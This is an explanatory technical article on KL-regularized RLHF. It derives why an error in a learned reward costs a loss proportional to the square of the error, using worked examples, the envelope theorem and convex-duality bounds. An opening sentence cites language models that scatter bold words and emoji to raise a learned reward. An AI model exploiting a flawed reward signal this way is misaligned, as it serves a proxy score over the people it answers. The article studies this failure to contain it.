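# Why reward-estimation error enters squared when a policy is optimized under a KL penalty

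## What is being optimized, and how is a policy's loss measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that its answers suit the people who read them. Developers ask people which of two answers they prefer, fit a numerical score called a reward to those judgments, and then train the model to produce answers with high rewards. Because the reward is estimated from limited data, it contains errors, and training for the reward alone tends to amplify them. For example, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, mention models that scatter bold words and emoji through their answers because those features happen to raise the learned reward.

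To contain this, developers commonly subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the model they started with, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of answers on which the reward is accurate, and it prevents the model from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

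Without the KL penalty, a small error in the learned reward can cause a loss proportional to the error. With the penalty, the loss on the penalized objective is proportional to the square of the error, so an error of 0.01 causes a loss on the order of 0.0001.

The squared law applies to training that keeps the KL penalty, and less of current practice now does. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* that nearly all RLHF for language models used the penalized objective. A year later, Lambert reported in *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training that many recipes for reasoning models and tool-using agents have no KL penalty, especially where an automatic check of the answer replaces the learned reward.

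### One prompt, three responses

Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt: A, B and C. A policy, written π, assigns a probability to each response. The reference policy, π_ref, is the fixed starting policy. In RLHF it is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on high-quality example answers). In this example, π_ref gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2.

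Each response also has a true reward r, the score that developers would maximize if they knew it. Let r be 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the reference policy gives the best response least often. Developers have only a learned reward r̂. The reward error for each response is Δ = r̂ − r.

The KL divergence of a policy from the reference policy is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a)·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)),

where the sum runs over the responses a. It is the average, over responses that π itself produces, of the logarithm of how much more likely π makes them than π_ref does. It equals zero when the policies coincide and is positive otherwise. If π gives any probability to a response that π_ref never produces, the divergence is infinite. A finite penalty therefore allows the trained policy to reweight the responses of the reference policy, but never to add new ones.

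The regularized objective puts the two together:

J(π) = E_π[r] − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here E_π[r] is the average true reward under π, and the positive number η sets the trade-off between reward and drift. A small η makes the penalty heavy and a large η makes it light. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, call η the inverse temperature, a name from physics. Many authors instead write the weight on the penalty as β = 1/η, so a large β means a heavy penalty. Rafailov and colleagues do this, as do Zhang and Zhang (2026) in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, write the penalty with η and use β for something unrelated. With many prompts, J is the average of the one-prompt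 objective over the prompts, and the policy can choose its probabilities for each prompt separately.

With η = 1, the reference policy has an average reward of 0.7 and no KL penalty, so J = 0.7. The greedy policy, which always answers C, gets the highest possible reward, 2, but its penalty is log(1/0.2) = 1.61, so J = 0.39, which is lower than the reference policy's J.

### The best policy and the best value

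The policy that maximizes J has a closed form. Define

π_r(a) = π_ref(a)·exp(η·r(a)) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(a)·exp(η·r(a)).

This is the Gibbs policy for the reward r. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and Z, the partition function, makes the results add up to 1. To see that nothing beats it, compute the KL divergence of an arbitrary policy π from π_r. Since log π_r(a) = log π_ref(a) + η·r(a) − log Z,

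KL(π‖π_r) = KL(π‖π_ref) − η·E_π[r] + log Z = log Z − η·J(π).

Solving for J gives

J(π) = (1/η)·log Z − (1/η)·KL(π‖π_r).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second can only lower J, and it vanishes only when π equals π_r. So the Gibbs policy is the unique maximizer, and the highest attainable J is the soft value

V(r) = (1/η)·log Σ π_ref(a)·exp(η·r(a)).

Hong and colleagues prove the same identity for infinite sets of responses, provided the integral that replaces the sum is finite. By this identity, any policy falls short of the maximum by exactly 1/η times its KL divergence from the Gibbs policy.

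For the three responses, with η = 1, the arithmetic is short.

| Response | π_ref | r | π_ref·exp(r) | Gibbs policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2.793 | 1 |

The soft value is log 2.793 = 1.027, compared with 0.7 for the reference policy and 0.39 for the greedy one. The definition of J gives the same number, since the Gibbs policy has an average reward of 1.350 and a penalty of 0.323.

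At the Gibbs policy, every response has the same adjusted reward, which is its reward minus its share of the penalty, (1/η)·log(π(a)/π_ref(a)). This property can be used to check the optimum. In the example, the adjusted reward is 1.027 for A, B and C, which equals V. Zhang and Zhang use the same property to train a policy by reducing the differences in adjusted reward among sampled answers to the same prompt.

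The Gibbs policy gives C a probability of about 99% at η = 5 but only 23% at η = 0.1, which is barely more than the reference policy gives it.

### How developers learn a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one on an absolute scale, so RLHF data usually consist of pairs: a prompt, two responses, and a label for the preferred one. Turning such labels into rewards requires a model of how people choose. The common one is the Bradley–Terry model, under which

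P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. In the example, people would prefer C to A 88% of the time (a difference of 2) and B to A 73% of the time (a difference of 1).

In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) recounts one derivation, which assumes that a person perceives each response's reward with some random noise and picks whichever looks better. Gumbel-distributed noise gives the logistic formula, while normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit very similarly in practice.

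Developers then choose the r̂ that makes the observed labels most probable, which means maximizing the sum of log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected)) over all comparisons. Suppose 100 people compare C with A and 88 choose C. If these are the only data, the best-fitting difference r̂(C) − r̂(A) is log(88/12) = 1.99, close to the true 2. If all 100 had chosen C, no finite difference would fit best, since a larger one would always fit better. Theorists usually rule this out by assuming that rewards lie in a bounded range.

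The formula depends only on differences between rewards. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 predict the same choices as rewards of 5, 6 and 7, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. In the older form of the model, each item has a positive strength and wins with probability proportional to it. Hamilton and colleagues state that these strengths are unique only up to a common factor. A reward is the logarithm of a strength, so the common factor becomes an added constant. Because people compare only answers to the same prompt, each prompt has its own arbitrary constant.

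Adding a constant c to the reward of every response to a prompt does not affect training. Each term π_ref(a)·exp(η·r(a)) is multiplied by exp(η·c), and so is Z, so the factor cancels and the Gibbs policy does not change. The value J rises by c for every policy, as does V, so the gap between any two policies is unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent when they differ only by a function of the prompt, and show that equivalent rewards give the same preferences and the same optimal policy. *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025) has a short proof for entropy regularization, the special case where π_ref gives all responses equal probability.

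For the reward error this means that only the differences within Δ matter. A learned reward that overrates every response to a prompt by 3 is, for training purposes, perfect. The errors (0.4, 0, −0.4) and (0.8, 0.4, 0) on A, B and C are the same error. A sensible measure of size should ignore the constant as well, and the simplest is the spread,

osc(Δ) = (largest value of Δ) − (smallest value of Δ),

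taken for one prompt. It is 0 for the uniform overrating and 0.8 for both versions of the other error. Someone who prefers to think in terms of the largest absolute error can choose the free constant to make that as small as possible, and the result is half the spread.

### The loss, and how it shrinks

Training on the learned reward leads to the Gibbs policy for r̂, written π̂, while the policy developers would have wanted is the Gibbs policy for r, written π*. The two differ by a simple factor: π̂(a) is proportional to π*(a)·exp(η·Δ(a)). The regularized suboptimality is

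J(π*) − J(π̂),

with the true reward inside J both times. By the identity above it equals (1/η)·KL(π̂‖π*). The definition assumes that the training step finds π̂ exactly. Real training does not, but the assumption, which Zhao and colleagues build into their 2024 analysis as a "policy improvement oracle", separates the damage that a wrong reward does from the damage of imperfect optimization.

Regularized suboptimality can behave very differently from the shortfall in true reward, E_π*[r] − E_π̂[r]. Suppose the learned reward overrates A by 0.4 and underrates C by 0.4. The trained policy then earns 0.254 less true reward than π*, but it stays closer to the reference policy and its penalty is 0.202 lower, so J falls by only 0.052. If the error is reversed, so that the learned reward underrates A and overrates C, the trained policy earns 0.207 more true reward than π*. J still falls, by 0.040,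 because the increase in penalty exceeds the increase in reward at η = 1. Ji and colleagues similarly warn that, for algorithms that learn by trial and error, very low accumulated loss on the regularized objective does not guarantee the best possible result on plain reward. A bound on regularized suboptimality is more useful to someone who accepts J as the right goal, penalty included, than to someone who sees the penalty as a training aid and cares only about reward.

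The rows below show how both quantities change as the error in the example shrinks. Each row has half the error of the row above it.

| Δ for A, B, C | Spread | Probability of C under π̂ | Shortfall in true reward | Regularized suboptimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0, −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.388 | 0.254 | 0.0520 |
| 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.459 | 0.123 | 0.0125 |
| 0.1, 0, −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.494 | 0.060 | 0.0030 |

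Each time the error halves, the shortfall in true reward roughly halves too. The regularized suboptimality falls by slightly more than a factor of four, and the factor approaches four as the error shrinks. Other sets of responses behave the same way, so halving a small reward error cuts the loss to about a quarter.

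## Why does a small reward error have no first-order effect?

In the three-response example, halving the reward error cut the regularized suboptimality to about a quarter. This happens because π* maximizes J, which is smooth, so J is nearly flat around π*. A small reward error moves the trained policy only slightly away from π*, and that small move lowers J very little. To make this exact, we need to track the policy from π* to π̂ as the error grows.

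### The loss as a divergence from the best policy

The starting point is the identity from the previous section, by which the loss of any policy π is

J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η)·KL(π‖π*).

The identity is exact, and it also holds for imperfectly trained policies, as long as they give zero probability to responses that π_ref never produces. Ji and colleagues point out that the Gibbs policy for a bounded learned reward always meets this condition, because multiplying a reference probability of zero by a finite factor still gives zero.

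The identity also holds regardless of whether the reward error comes from too few comparisons or from a family of candidate rewards too simple to contain the true reward r. Hong and colleagues study the second case, in which some error remains even with unlimited data, and note that the formula for π* does not require the family to contain r.

J is nearly flat around its maximum at π*. In the three-response example, moving 0.01 of probability from C to A, starting at π*, lowers the average reward by 0.02, since A earns 2 less than C. It also lowers the penalty by 0.0196, because it brings the policy closer to the reference policy, which gives A more probability and C less than π* does. J falls by the difference, which is less than 0.0004. Moving 0.02 of probability instead lowers J by 0.0015, about four times as much.

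At π*, every response has the same adjusted reward, which is its reward minus its share of the penalty. Moving a small amount of probability from one response to another changes J, to first order, by that amount times the difference between their adjusted rewards. That difference is zero at π*, so the reward and the penalty change by nearly the same amount.

### Following the policy from π* to π̂

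A reward error does not move probability between just two responses. It tilts the whole policy, so that π̂(a) is proportional to π*(a)·exp(η·Δ(a)). To see how the loss builds up, introduce the error gradually. For t between 0 and 1, let

π_t(a) = π*(a)·exp(tηΔ(a) − ψ(t)), where ψ(t) = log Σ π*(a)·exp(tηΔ(a)).

The term ψ(t) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At t = 0 the policy is π*, and at t = 1 it is π̂. In between, π_t is the Gibbs policy for the reward r + tΔ, which contains a fraction t of the error.

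Differentiating the definition shows how fast each probability changes:

dπ_t(a)/dt = η·π_t(a)·(Δ(a) − E_{π_t}[Δ]).

A response gains probability when the learned reward overrates it by more than the current average, and loses probability otherwise. Multiply by any quantity f(a) and sum over the responses, and the result is a general rule:

d/dt E_{π_t}[f] = η·Cov_{π_t}(f, Δ).

The covariance, Cov(f, Δ) = E[f·Δ] − E[f]·E[Δ], is positive when f and the error Δ tend to be high on the same responses. If f is Δ, the covariance is the variance of Δ, so the average error rises along the path at rate η·Var_{π_t}(Δ).

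Let L(t) be the loss J(π*) − J(π_t). The identity and the definition of π_t give

L(t) = (1/η)·KL(π_t‖π*) = t·E_{π_t}[Δ] − ψ(t)/η.

Now differentiate. The product rule gives E_{π_t}[Δ] + t·η·Var_{π_t}(Δ) for the first part. The derivative of ψ(t)/η is E_{π_t}[Δ], because differentiating the logarithm of a sum of exponentials produces an average. The two averages cancel:

L′(t) = η·t·Var_{π_t}(Δ).

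Since L(0) = 0, adding up the slope from 0 to 1 gives the loss from the full error:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = η·∫₀¹ t·Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt.

With many prompts, the loss is the average of this expression over the prompts. The factor t makes the slope of the loss zero at the start of the path, so the first small part of the error adds almost no loss. Adding a constant to Δ does not change the variance, as expected, because a constant error causes no loss.

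When the error is small, all the policies on the path are close to π*, and the variance hardly changes along it. It can then come outside the integral. The integral of t from 0 to 1 is one half, so the leading term of the loss is

(η/2)·Var_{π*}(Δ).

Doubling every entry of Δ quadruples its variance, which gives the squared law.

The next table shows the path for the error (0.4, 0, −0.4) on A, B and C at η = 1. The last column gives the leading term, computed for t times the error.

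| t | Probability of C | Average error | Variance of the error | Loss L(t) | Leading term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.529 | −0.140 | 0.0937 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.494 | −0.116 | 0.0983 | 0.0030 | 0.0029 |
| 0.5 | 0.459 | −0.091 | 0.1022 | 0.0125 | 0.0117 |
| 1 | 0.388 | −0.038 | 0.1074 | 0.0520 | 0.0468 |

The leading term underestimates the loss here because the variance rises along the path. The error shifts probability from C, which π* favors, toward A, so the policy is spread more evenly over the two responses whose errors differ most. If the error has the opposite sign, probability concentrates on C, the variance falls to 0.0714, and the loss is 0.0396, which is less than the leading term. The leading term is the same in both cases because flipping the sign of the error doesn't change its variance. For small errors, the correction scales with the cube of the error, so it becomes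 negligible relative to the leading term as the error shrinks.

Zhao and colleagues (2024) reached the variance with a shorter derivation. They applied the mean value theorem to the loss along this path, which shows that the loss equals η·γ·Var_{π_γ}(Δ) for some γ between 0 and 1. The lemma in their main text omits the factor γ, which makes the equality false. In the three-response example, η times the variance is at least 0.093 everywhere on the path, while the loss is 0.052. Their later argument uses the lemma only as an upper bound, and that bound is correct.

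Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, tested the leading term in simulations of seven small multi-step decision problems, where the errors are in estimated long-run values. Liu averaged the second-order formula over the random estimation errors and compared the result with the measured loss. The losses ranged over four orders of magnitude, and at a million samples per choice the formula agreed with them to within 2.1%.

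### What cancels

The general rule also shows where the first-order effect goes. Take f to be the true reward. Along the path, the average true reward changes at the rate

d/dt E_{π_t}[r] = η·Cov_{π_t}(r, Δ).

For the penalty, use the fact that log(π_t/π_ref) equals η·r + tη·Δ plus a constant. Changes in the logarithm itself contribute nothing to the average, since the probabilities always add up to 1. So the rule applies with f equal to the logarithm, and the penalty changes at the rate

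d/dt (1/η)·KL(π_t‖π_ref) = η·Cov_{π_t}(r, Δ) + η·t·Var_{π_t}(Δ).

Subtracting the change in the penalty from the change in the true reward cancels the covariances and leaves −η·t·Var_{π_t}(Δ), as before. This is zero at t = 0, where the true reward and the penalty both change at the rate η·Cov_{π*}(r, Δ), so J does not change to first order.

For the error (0.4, 0, −0.4), the covariance is −0.234, so the first-order estimate is that the reward and the penalty both fall by 0.234. The reward actually falls by 0.254 and the penalty by 0.202. With a quarter of the error, the estimate is 0.0586 and the actual falls are 0.0600 and 0.0570, respectively. As the error shrinks, each change gets closer to the estimate relative to its size, and the gap between the two changes shrinks faster than the changes themselves.

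The covariance also explains why the reversed error raised the true reward in the previous section. That error is high where the true reward is high, so the covariance is +0.234. If we measure only the true reward and ignore the KL penalty, nothing offsets the covariance term, so the effect of a small error is proportional to the error.

### The envelope theorem

Economists call this cancellation the envelope theorem. When conditions change slightly, the best attainable value changes, to first order, as if the choice had stayed the same. The choice does adjust, but this adds only a second-order amount, because a small move in any direction from the best choice has no first-order effect on the value.

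A firm sells its product at a price of 10 and spends q²/2 to produce q units. Its profit, 10q − q²/2, is highest at q = 10, where it equals 50. If the price rises to 10.1, the firm gains 10 × 0.1 = 1 from the units it already makes. Raising output to 10.1 adds only another 0.005.

The same flatness means that a firm loses little if it gets the price slightly wrong. If the price is still 10 but the firm believes it is 10.1, it produces 10.1 units and earns 49.995. The price error of 0.1 lowers its profit by 0.005, and an error of 0.2 would lower it by 0.02. When a policy maximizes J under a learned reward, the learned reward corresponds to the mistaken price, the policy to the firm's output, and the KL penalty to the rising cost.

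In the notation of policies, the theorem says how the soft value changes as the error enters the reward:

d/dt V(r + tΔ) = E_{π_t}[Δ].

Each response's change in reward counts in proportion to its current probability, and the readjustment of the probabilities does not appear. Adding up the slopes gives V(r̂) − V(r), the amount by which the error raises the best value that training appears to reach. But the learned reward also misstates the value of π̂ itself, by E_π̂[Δ]. The true J(π̂) is therefore V(r̂) − E_π̂[Δ], and the loss is

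J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − ∫₀¹ E_{π_t}[Δ] dt.

This is a difference between two areas. On a plot of the average error against t, the integral is the signed area under the curve, and E_π̂[Δ] is the signed area of a rectangle of width 1 whose height is the curve's final value. The curve rises at the rate η·Var_{π_t}(Δ), so the rectangle's area is larger, and the excess is roughly a triangle with base 1 and height η·Var(Δ). The triangle's area is (η/2)·Var(Δ), the leading term again. In the example, the rectangle's area is −0.038 and the curve's is −0.090, a difference of 0.052.

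Brekelmans, Masrani and colleagues (2020), in *All in the Exponential Family*, used this picture to estimate how probable a generative model makes its data. They connected two distributions by the same kind of path and applied thermodynamic integration, a technique from statistical physics that expresses the log ratio of two partition functions as the area under a curve of averages. They showed that the error from approximating this area with rectangles is exactly a sum of KL divergences. A single rectangle with its height taken from the end of the path, as in the loss formula, overestimates the area. Taking the height from the start underestimates it, and the error is then the KL divergence with its arguments reversed.

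Both rectangles together bracket the change in the soft value, as an identity in Liu's proof also shows:

E_π*[Δ] ≤ V(r̂) − V(r) ≤ E_π̂[Δ].

In the example, −0.140 ≤ −0.090 ≤ −0.038.

According to Zhao and colleagues, older proofs usually bounded the loss by the full width of the bracket, E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ]. This step keeps the square, so those proofs lost it elsewhere. The width equals η·∫₀¹ Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt, which is also quadratic in the error and only about twice the loss. In the example the width is 0.102, and halving the error reduces it to 0.025.

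The next step in the argument replaced the difference between the two averages with separate bounds on the average absolute error under each policy. This made the overall bound too loose, because π̂ and π* are nearly the same policy, so the two averages nearly cancel, and separate bounds ignore that cancellation. The average absolute error is 0.283 under π* and 0.272 under π̂, so the bounds add up to 0.555, more than ten times the loss. When the error is halved, their sum falls only by about half, to 0.280, which is why the analysis predicted a loss proportional to the error.

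### Two responses

The smallest example has two responses, each with probability 0.5 under the reference policy. The better response's true reward is δ/2 higher than the other's, but its learned reward is δ/2 lower, so the spread of the error is δ.

With a uniform reference, the Gibbs policy depends only on the gap between the two rewards. The best policy π* gives the better response a probability of p = σ(ηδ/2), and the trained policy π̂ gives it 1 − p. The policies are mirror images, so they are equally far from the uniform reference and have the same penalty. The whole loss is then a loss of reward. It equals the probability that has moved to the worse response, 2p − 1, times the true gap, δ/2. Since 2σ(x) − 1 = tanh(x/2), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent,

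J(π*) − J(π̂) = (δ/2)·tanh(ηδ/4).

The hyperbolic tangent of a small number is close to the number itself, so for small ηδ the loss is about ηδ²/8. The leading term of the general formula gives the same value, because the variance of the error is close to δ²/4 when the two responses are almost equally likely.

Without a penalty, the best policy always gives the response with the higher learned reward. Here that is the worse response, so the loss is the entire gap. The table compares the two cases at η = 1.

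| Spread δ | True gap | Probability moved, with penalty | Loss with penalty | Loss without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0997 | 0.0199 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0500 | 0.0050 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0250 | 0.0012 | 0.05 |

With the KL penalty, the loss is the amount of probability moved times the reward gap between the responses, and both factors shrink with the error δ. A smaller error moves less probability and can only reverse the order of responses whose rewards are closer together. Without the penalty, any error that reverses the order, however small, moves all of the probability, so only the gap shrinks.

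Because π* and π̂ have equal penalties in this example, the cancellation between reward and penalty is hard to see until we look halfway along the path. At t = 0.5 the error exactly offsets the true gap, and the policy is uniform. For δ = 0.4, moving from π* to the uniform policy lowers the reward by 0.0100 and the penalty by 0.0050, so J falls by 0.0050. Moving on to π̂ lowers the reward by another 0.0100, but the penalty rises by 0.0050 because the policy is moving away from the reference again. J falls by 0.0149 over this second half, three times as much as over the first, as a loss proportional to t² requires.

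The halfway point is also the safest choice for someone who knows the size of the gap but not its direction. Liu proves that for any policy, the losses under the two possible directions add up to at least (2/η)·log cosh(ηδ/4), where cosh is the hyperbolic cosine. For δ = 0.4 and η = 1, this bound is 0.0100, and the uniform policy attains it, losing 0.0050 in either direction. Hedging therefore cuts the loss from a wrong estimate to a quarter, but it cannot remove the second-order loss.

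Ji and colleagues found the same pattern with K responses and a uniform reference. They compared two reward functions that differ by order d on one response, and asked how much a policy must lose if it is chosen without knowing which one is true. With strong regularization the loss is of order ηd²/K, compared with order d without the penalty. The factor of 1/K comes from the variance, because an error of size d on a single response with probability about 1/K has variance about d²/K.

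### The jump without a penalty

The next table keeps the true gap fixed and changes only the learned gap, which shows the difference between the two kinds of maximizer most clearly. The better response's true reward is 0.2 higher than the other's, and η = 1. Each policy's loss is measured in the objective it maximizes, which is J with the penalty and plain reward without it.

| Learned gap | Spread of the error | Probability of the better response, with penalty | Loss with penalty | Loss without penalty |
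|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.550 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.0012 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.502 | 0.0045 | 0 |
| −0.01 | 0.21 | 0.498 | 0.0055 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.450 | 0.0199 | 0.2 |

For errors below 0.2, the unpenalized maximizer loses nothing, while the penalized one already has a small loss. But developers do not know the true reward gap. If the spread of the error is δ, the learned reward can reverse any true gap smaller than δ, so the loss can be anything up to δ. Without the penalty, a bound that holds for every true reward is therefore linear in δ, even though a small error causes no loss when the true reward has a clear winner.

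The Gibbs policy changes smoothly with the learned gap instead of jumping at a threshold. It gives the better response a probability of σ(η·gap), which rises by at most η/4 per unit of learned gap. At η = 1, changing the learned gap from 0.01 to −0.01 moves 0.005 of the probability, while the same change moves all of it in the unpenalized policy. As η grows, the curve steepens, and in the limit it becomes the unpenalized policy's jump.

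In Liu's proof, the square comes from smoothness. As a function of the learned reward, the loss is never negative, because no policy does better than π*, and it is zero when the learned reward is correct. A smooth function has zero slope at its minimum, so for small errors the second derivatives there determine the size of the loss. Those derivatives are η times the covariances of the response probabilities under π*, which is another way to obtain (η/2)·Var_{π*}(Δ).

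Without a penalty, the loss is also never negative and is zero when the learned reward is correct, but it is not smooth. The best attainable reward is then the larger of the two rewards, and its graph against the gap between them has a corner where the gap is zero. By the envelope theorem, the slope of that graph is the probability of the first response, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the corner. The soft value rounds off the corner, so the slope rises continuously between 0 and 1.

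## How do strong convexity and smoothness give the squared bound?

The leading term, (η/2)·Var_{π*}(Δ), approximates the loss when the error is small, but it can be too low for larger errors. In the three-response example it was 0.0468 and the loss was 0.0520. A guarantee needs an upper bound that holds for every true reward and every error:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/8)·osc(Δ)².

The constant 1/8 in the bound is the smallest that works. The bound follows from two properties. The KL penalty is strongly convex, meaning it curves at least as much as a certain quadratic, so a small reward error cannot move the policy far. The soft value V is smooth, meaning it curves at most as much as a certain quadratic, so a small move lowers the objective only slightly. Each property implies the other.

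### How much the penalty curves

A convex function lies on or above each of its tangents. It is strongly convex with constant α if, at distance d from the point of contact, the gap above the tangent is at least (α/2)·d². It is smooth with constant L if the gap is at most (L/2)·d². The function x² has both properties, with α = L = 2. The function x⁴ is too flat near zero to be strongly convex and too steep far from zero to be smooth.

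The L1 norm, ‖π′ − π‖₁, measures the distance between two policies by adding up the absolute changes in probability. Moving 0.1 of probability from one response to another gives a distance of 0.2. For reward errors, the matching norm is the sup norm, ‖Δ‖∞, which is the largest absolute error on any response. The two norms are dual to each other, so when the policy changes from π to π′, the average error changes by at most ‖π′ − π‖₁·‖Δ‖∞.

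This can be tightened. Changes in probability add up to zero, so subtracting a constant from Δ does not affect the change in the average. Subtracting the midpoint of the errors leaves a largest absolute error of half the spread, and therefore

|E_π′[Δ] − E_π[Δ]| ≤ ‖π′ − π‖₁·osc(Δ)/2.

The penalty is h(π) = (1/η)·KL(π‖π_ref). At π′, the tangent to h taken at π lies below h by exactly (1/η)·KL(π′‖π). This gap, and therefore the curvature of the penalty, doesn't depend on π_ref, because π_ref appears only in a term linear in π, which the tangent matches exactly.

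Pinsker's inequality gives the minimum curvature:

KL(π′‖π) ≥ ½·‖π′ − π‖₁².

So h is strongly convex in the L1 norm with constant 1/η. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists the case with η = 1 and entropy in place of the KL divergence as a standard example.

The inequality is nearly exact for two responses with similar probabilities. Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45) covers an L1 distance of 0.1, so the lower bound is 0.0050, and the KL divergence is also 0.0050. When one response is rare, the divergence can be much larger than the bound. Moving from (0.99, 0.01) to (0.94, 0.06) covers the same distance, but the divergence is 0.0588.

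The choice of norm greatly affects the final bound. The KL divergence is also strongly convex in the Euclidean norm, with the same constant, but that norm is its own dual, so the bound would depend on the sum of the squared errors over all responses. With 1,000 responses and an error of 0.1 or −0.1 on each, measuring the error in the Euclidean norm gives a bound of 5η, while the sup norm gives 0.005η. A language model has far more than 1,000 possible responses, so a useful bound cannot grow with their number.

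KL divergence has no upper bound that matches Pinsker's lower bound and is independent of the number of responses. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) shows that a policy's divergence from the uniform policy over d responses is at most (d/2) times the squared L1 distance. The factor of d cannot be removed, because moving a small probability ε from one of d equally likely responses to another creates a divergence of about dε², while Pinsker's lower bound is 2ε². So after showing that π̂ is close to π* in L1, a proof has to use the size of the reward error a second time to bound the loss, rather than convert the L1 distance directly.

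### How much the soft value curves

The soft value V(r) is the best attainable J, which is the maximum over policies of E_π[r] − h(π). This makes V the convex conjugate of h. By the envelope theorem, the derivative of V with respect to a response's reward is the probability that the Gibbs policy assigns to that response. The curvature of V is therefore determined by how fast the Gibbs policy changes with the reward.

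Since π̂(a) is proportional to π*(a)·exp(η·Δ(a)), the logarithm of π̂(a)/π*(a) equals η·Δ(a) minus a constant. Averaging this logarithm under π̂ gives KL(π̂‖π*), and averaging it under π* gives −KL(π*‖π̂). Subtracting removes the constant:

KL(π̂‖π*) + KL(π*‖π̂) = η·(E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ]).

By Pinsker's inequality, each divergence on the left is at least half the squared L1 distance, so the left side is at least ‖π̂ − π*‖₁². The right side is at most η·‖π̂ − π*‖₁·osc(Δ)/2. Dividing both by the distance gives

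‖π̂ − π*‖₁ ≤ η·osc(Δ)/2.

In the three-response example with the error (0.4, 0, −0.4), the limit is 0.4 and the policy moves by 0.282.

A heavier penalty means a smaller η, so the policy moves less for the same error. If each reward changes by at most some amount, the absolute changes in the slopes of V sum to at most η times that amount, so V is smooth in the sup norm with constant η.

More generally, a function is strongly convex with constant σ exactly when its conjugate is smooth in the dual norm with constant 1/σ, a theorem cited in *Mirror Duality in Convex Optimization* (2023). *Discrete choice prox-functions on the simplex* (2019) uses this theorem with the L1 and sup norms in the economics of consumer choice, where a surplus function takes the place of V.

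### The loss as a gap below the soft value

For a fixed policy, J is a weighted sum of the rewards minus a penalty that does not depend on them. Plotting J against the reward therefore gives a straight line for each policy (or a plane, with several responses), and V is the highest of these at each point.

The line for π̂ touches V at r̂, the reward for which π̂ is the best policy, and lies below V elsewhere, so it is the tangent to V at r̂. At the true reward r, the line has height J(π̂) and V has height J(π*), and the loss is the gap between them.

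Mathematicians call the gap between a convex function and its tangent a Bregman divergence. For V, with the tangent at r̂ and the gap measured at r, it is

D_V(r, r̂) = V(r) − V(r̂) − Σ π̂(a)·(r(a) − r̂(a)) = J(π*) − J(π̂).

The sum equals −E_π̂[Δ]. In the example, V(r) is 1.027, V(r̂) is 0.937 and E_π̂[Δ] is −0.038. The tangent has height 0.937 + 0.038 = 0.975 at r, so the gap is 1.027 − 0.975 = 0.052, as before.

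The order of the arguments matters slightly. Drawing the tangent at r and measuring the gap at r̂ gives (1/η)·KL(π*‖π̂), which is 0.0497 in the example. That would be the loss if r̂ were the true reward and training had used r.

### Three derivations of the bound

The distance that the policy moves already gives a squared bound. The loss is at most E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ], because that difference is the loss plus (1/η)·KL(π*‖π̂). The difference is at most the L1 distance times osc(Δ)/2, and the distance is at most η·osc(Δ)/2, so

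J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/4)·osc(Δ)².

The reward error appears twice here. It limits how far the policy moves, and it limits how much each unit of movement can cost.

This argument overcharges, because it treats the whole error as if it had acted on the whole movement. Using the smoothness of V avoids this. A function that is smooth with constant η lies above its tangent by at most η/2 times the squared distance, and the loss is exactly such a gap:

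J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (η/2)·‖Δ‖∞².

*Online-to-PAC Conversions* (2023) proves the general version of this step. The loss is the average, over the path of policies π_t from π* to π̂, of the difference between E_π̂[Δ] and E_{π_t}[Δ]. At point t, a fraction 1 − t of the error remains to be added, so π_t is within η·(1 − t)·osc(Δ)/2 of π̂. The average of 1 − t over the path is one half, which halves the bound.

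Adding a constant to Δ changes its sup norm but not the loss. Choosing the constant that minimizes the sup norm reduces it to osc(Δ)/2, so the bound becomes (η/8)·osc(Δ)².

The variance formula from the previous section gives the same constant without Pinsker's inequality. The variance of a quantity is at most its average squared distance from any fixed point. Every response's error is within osc(Δ)/2 of the midpoint between the largest and smallest errors, so the variance is at most osc(Δ)²/4 under every policy on the path. Substituting this into η·∫₀¹ t·Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt gives the bound (η/8)·osc(Δ)², since the integral of t is one half.

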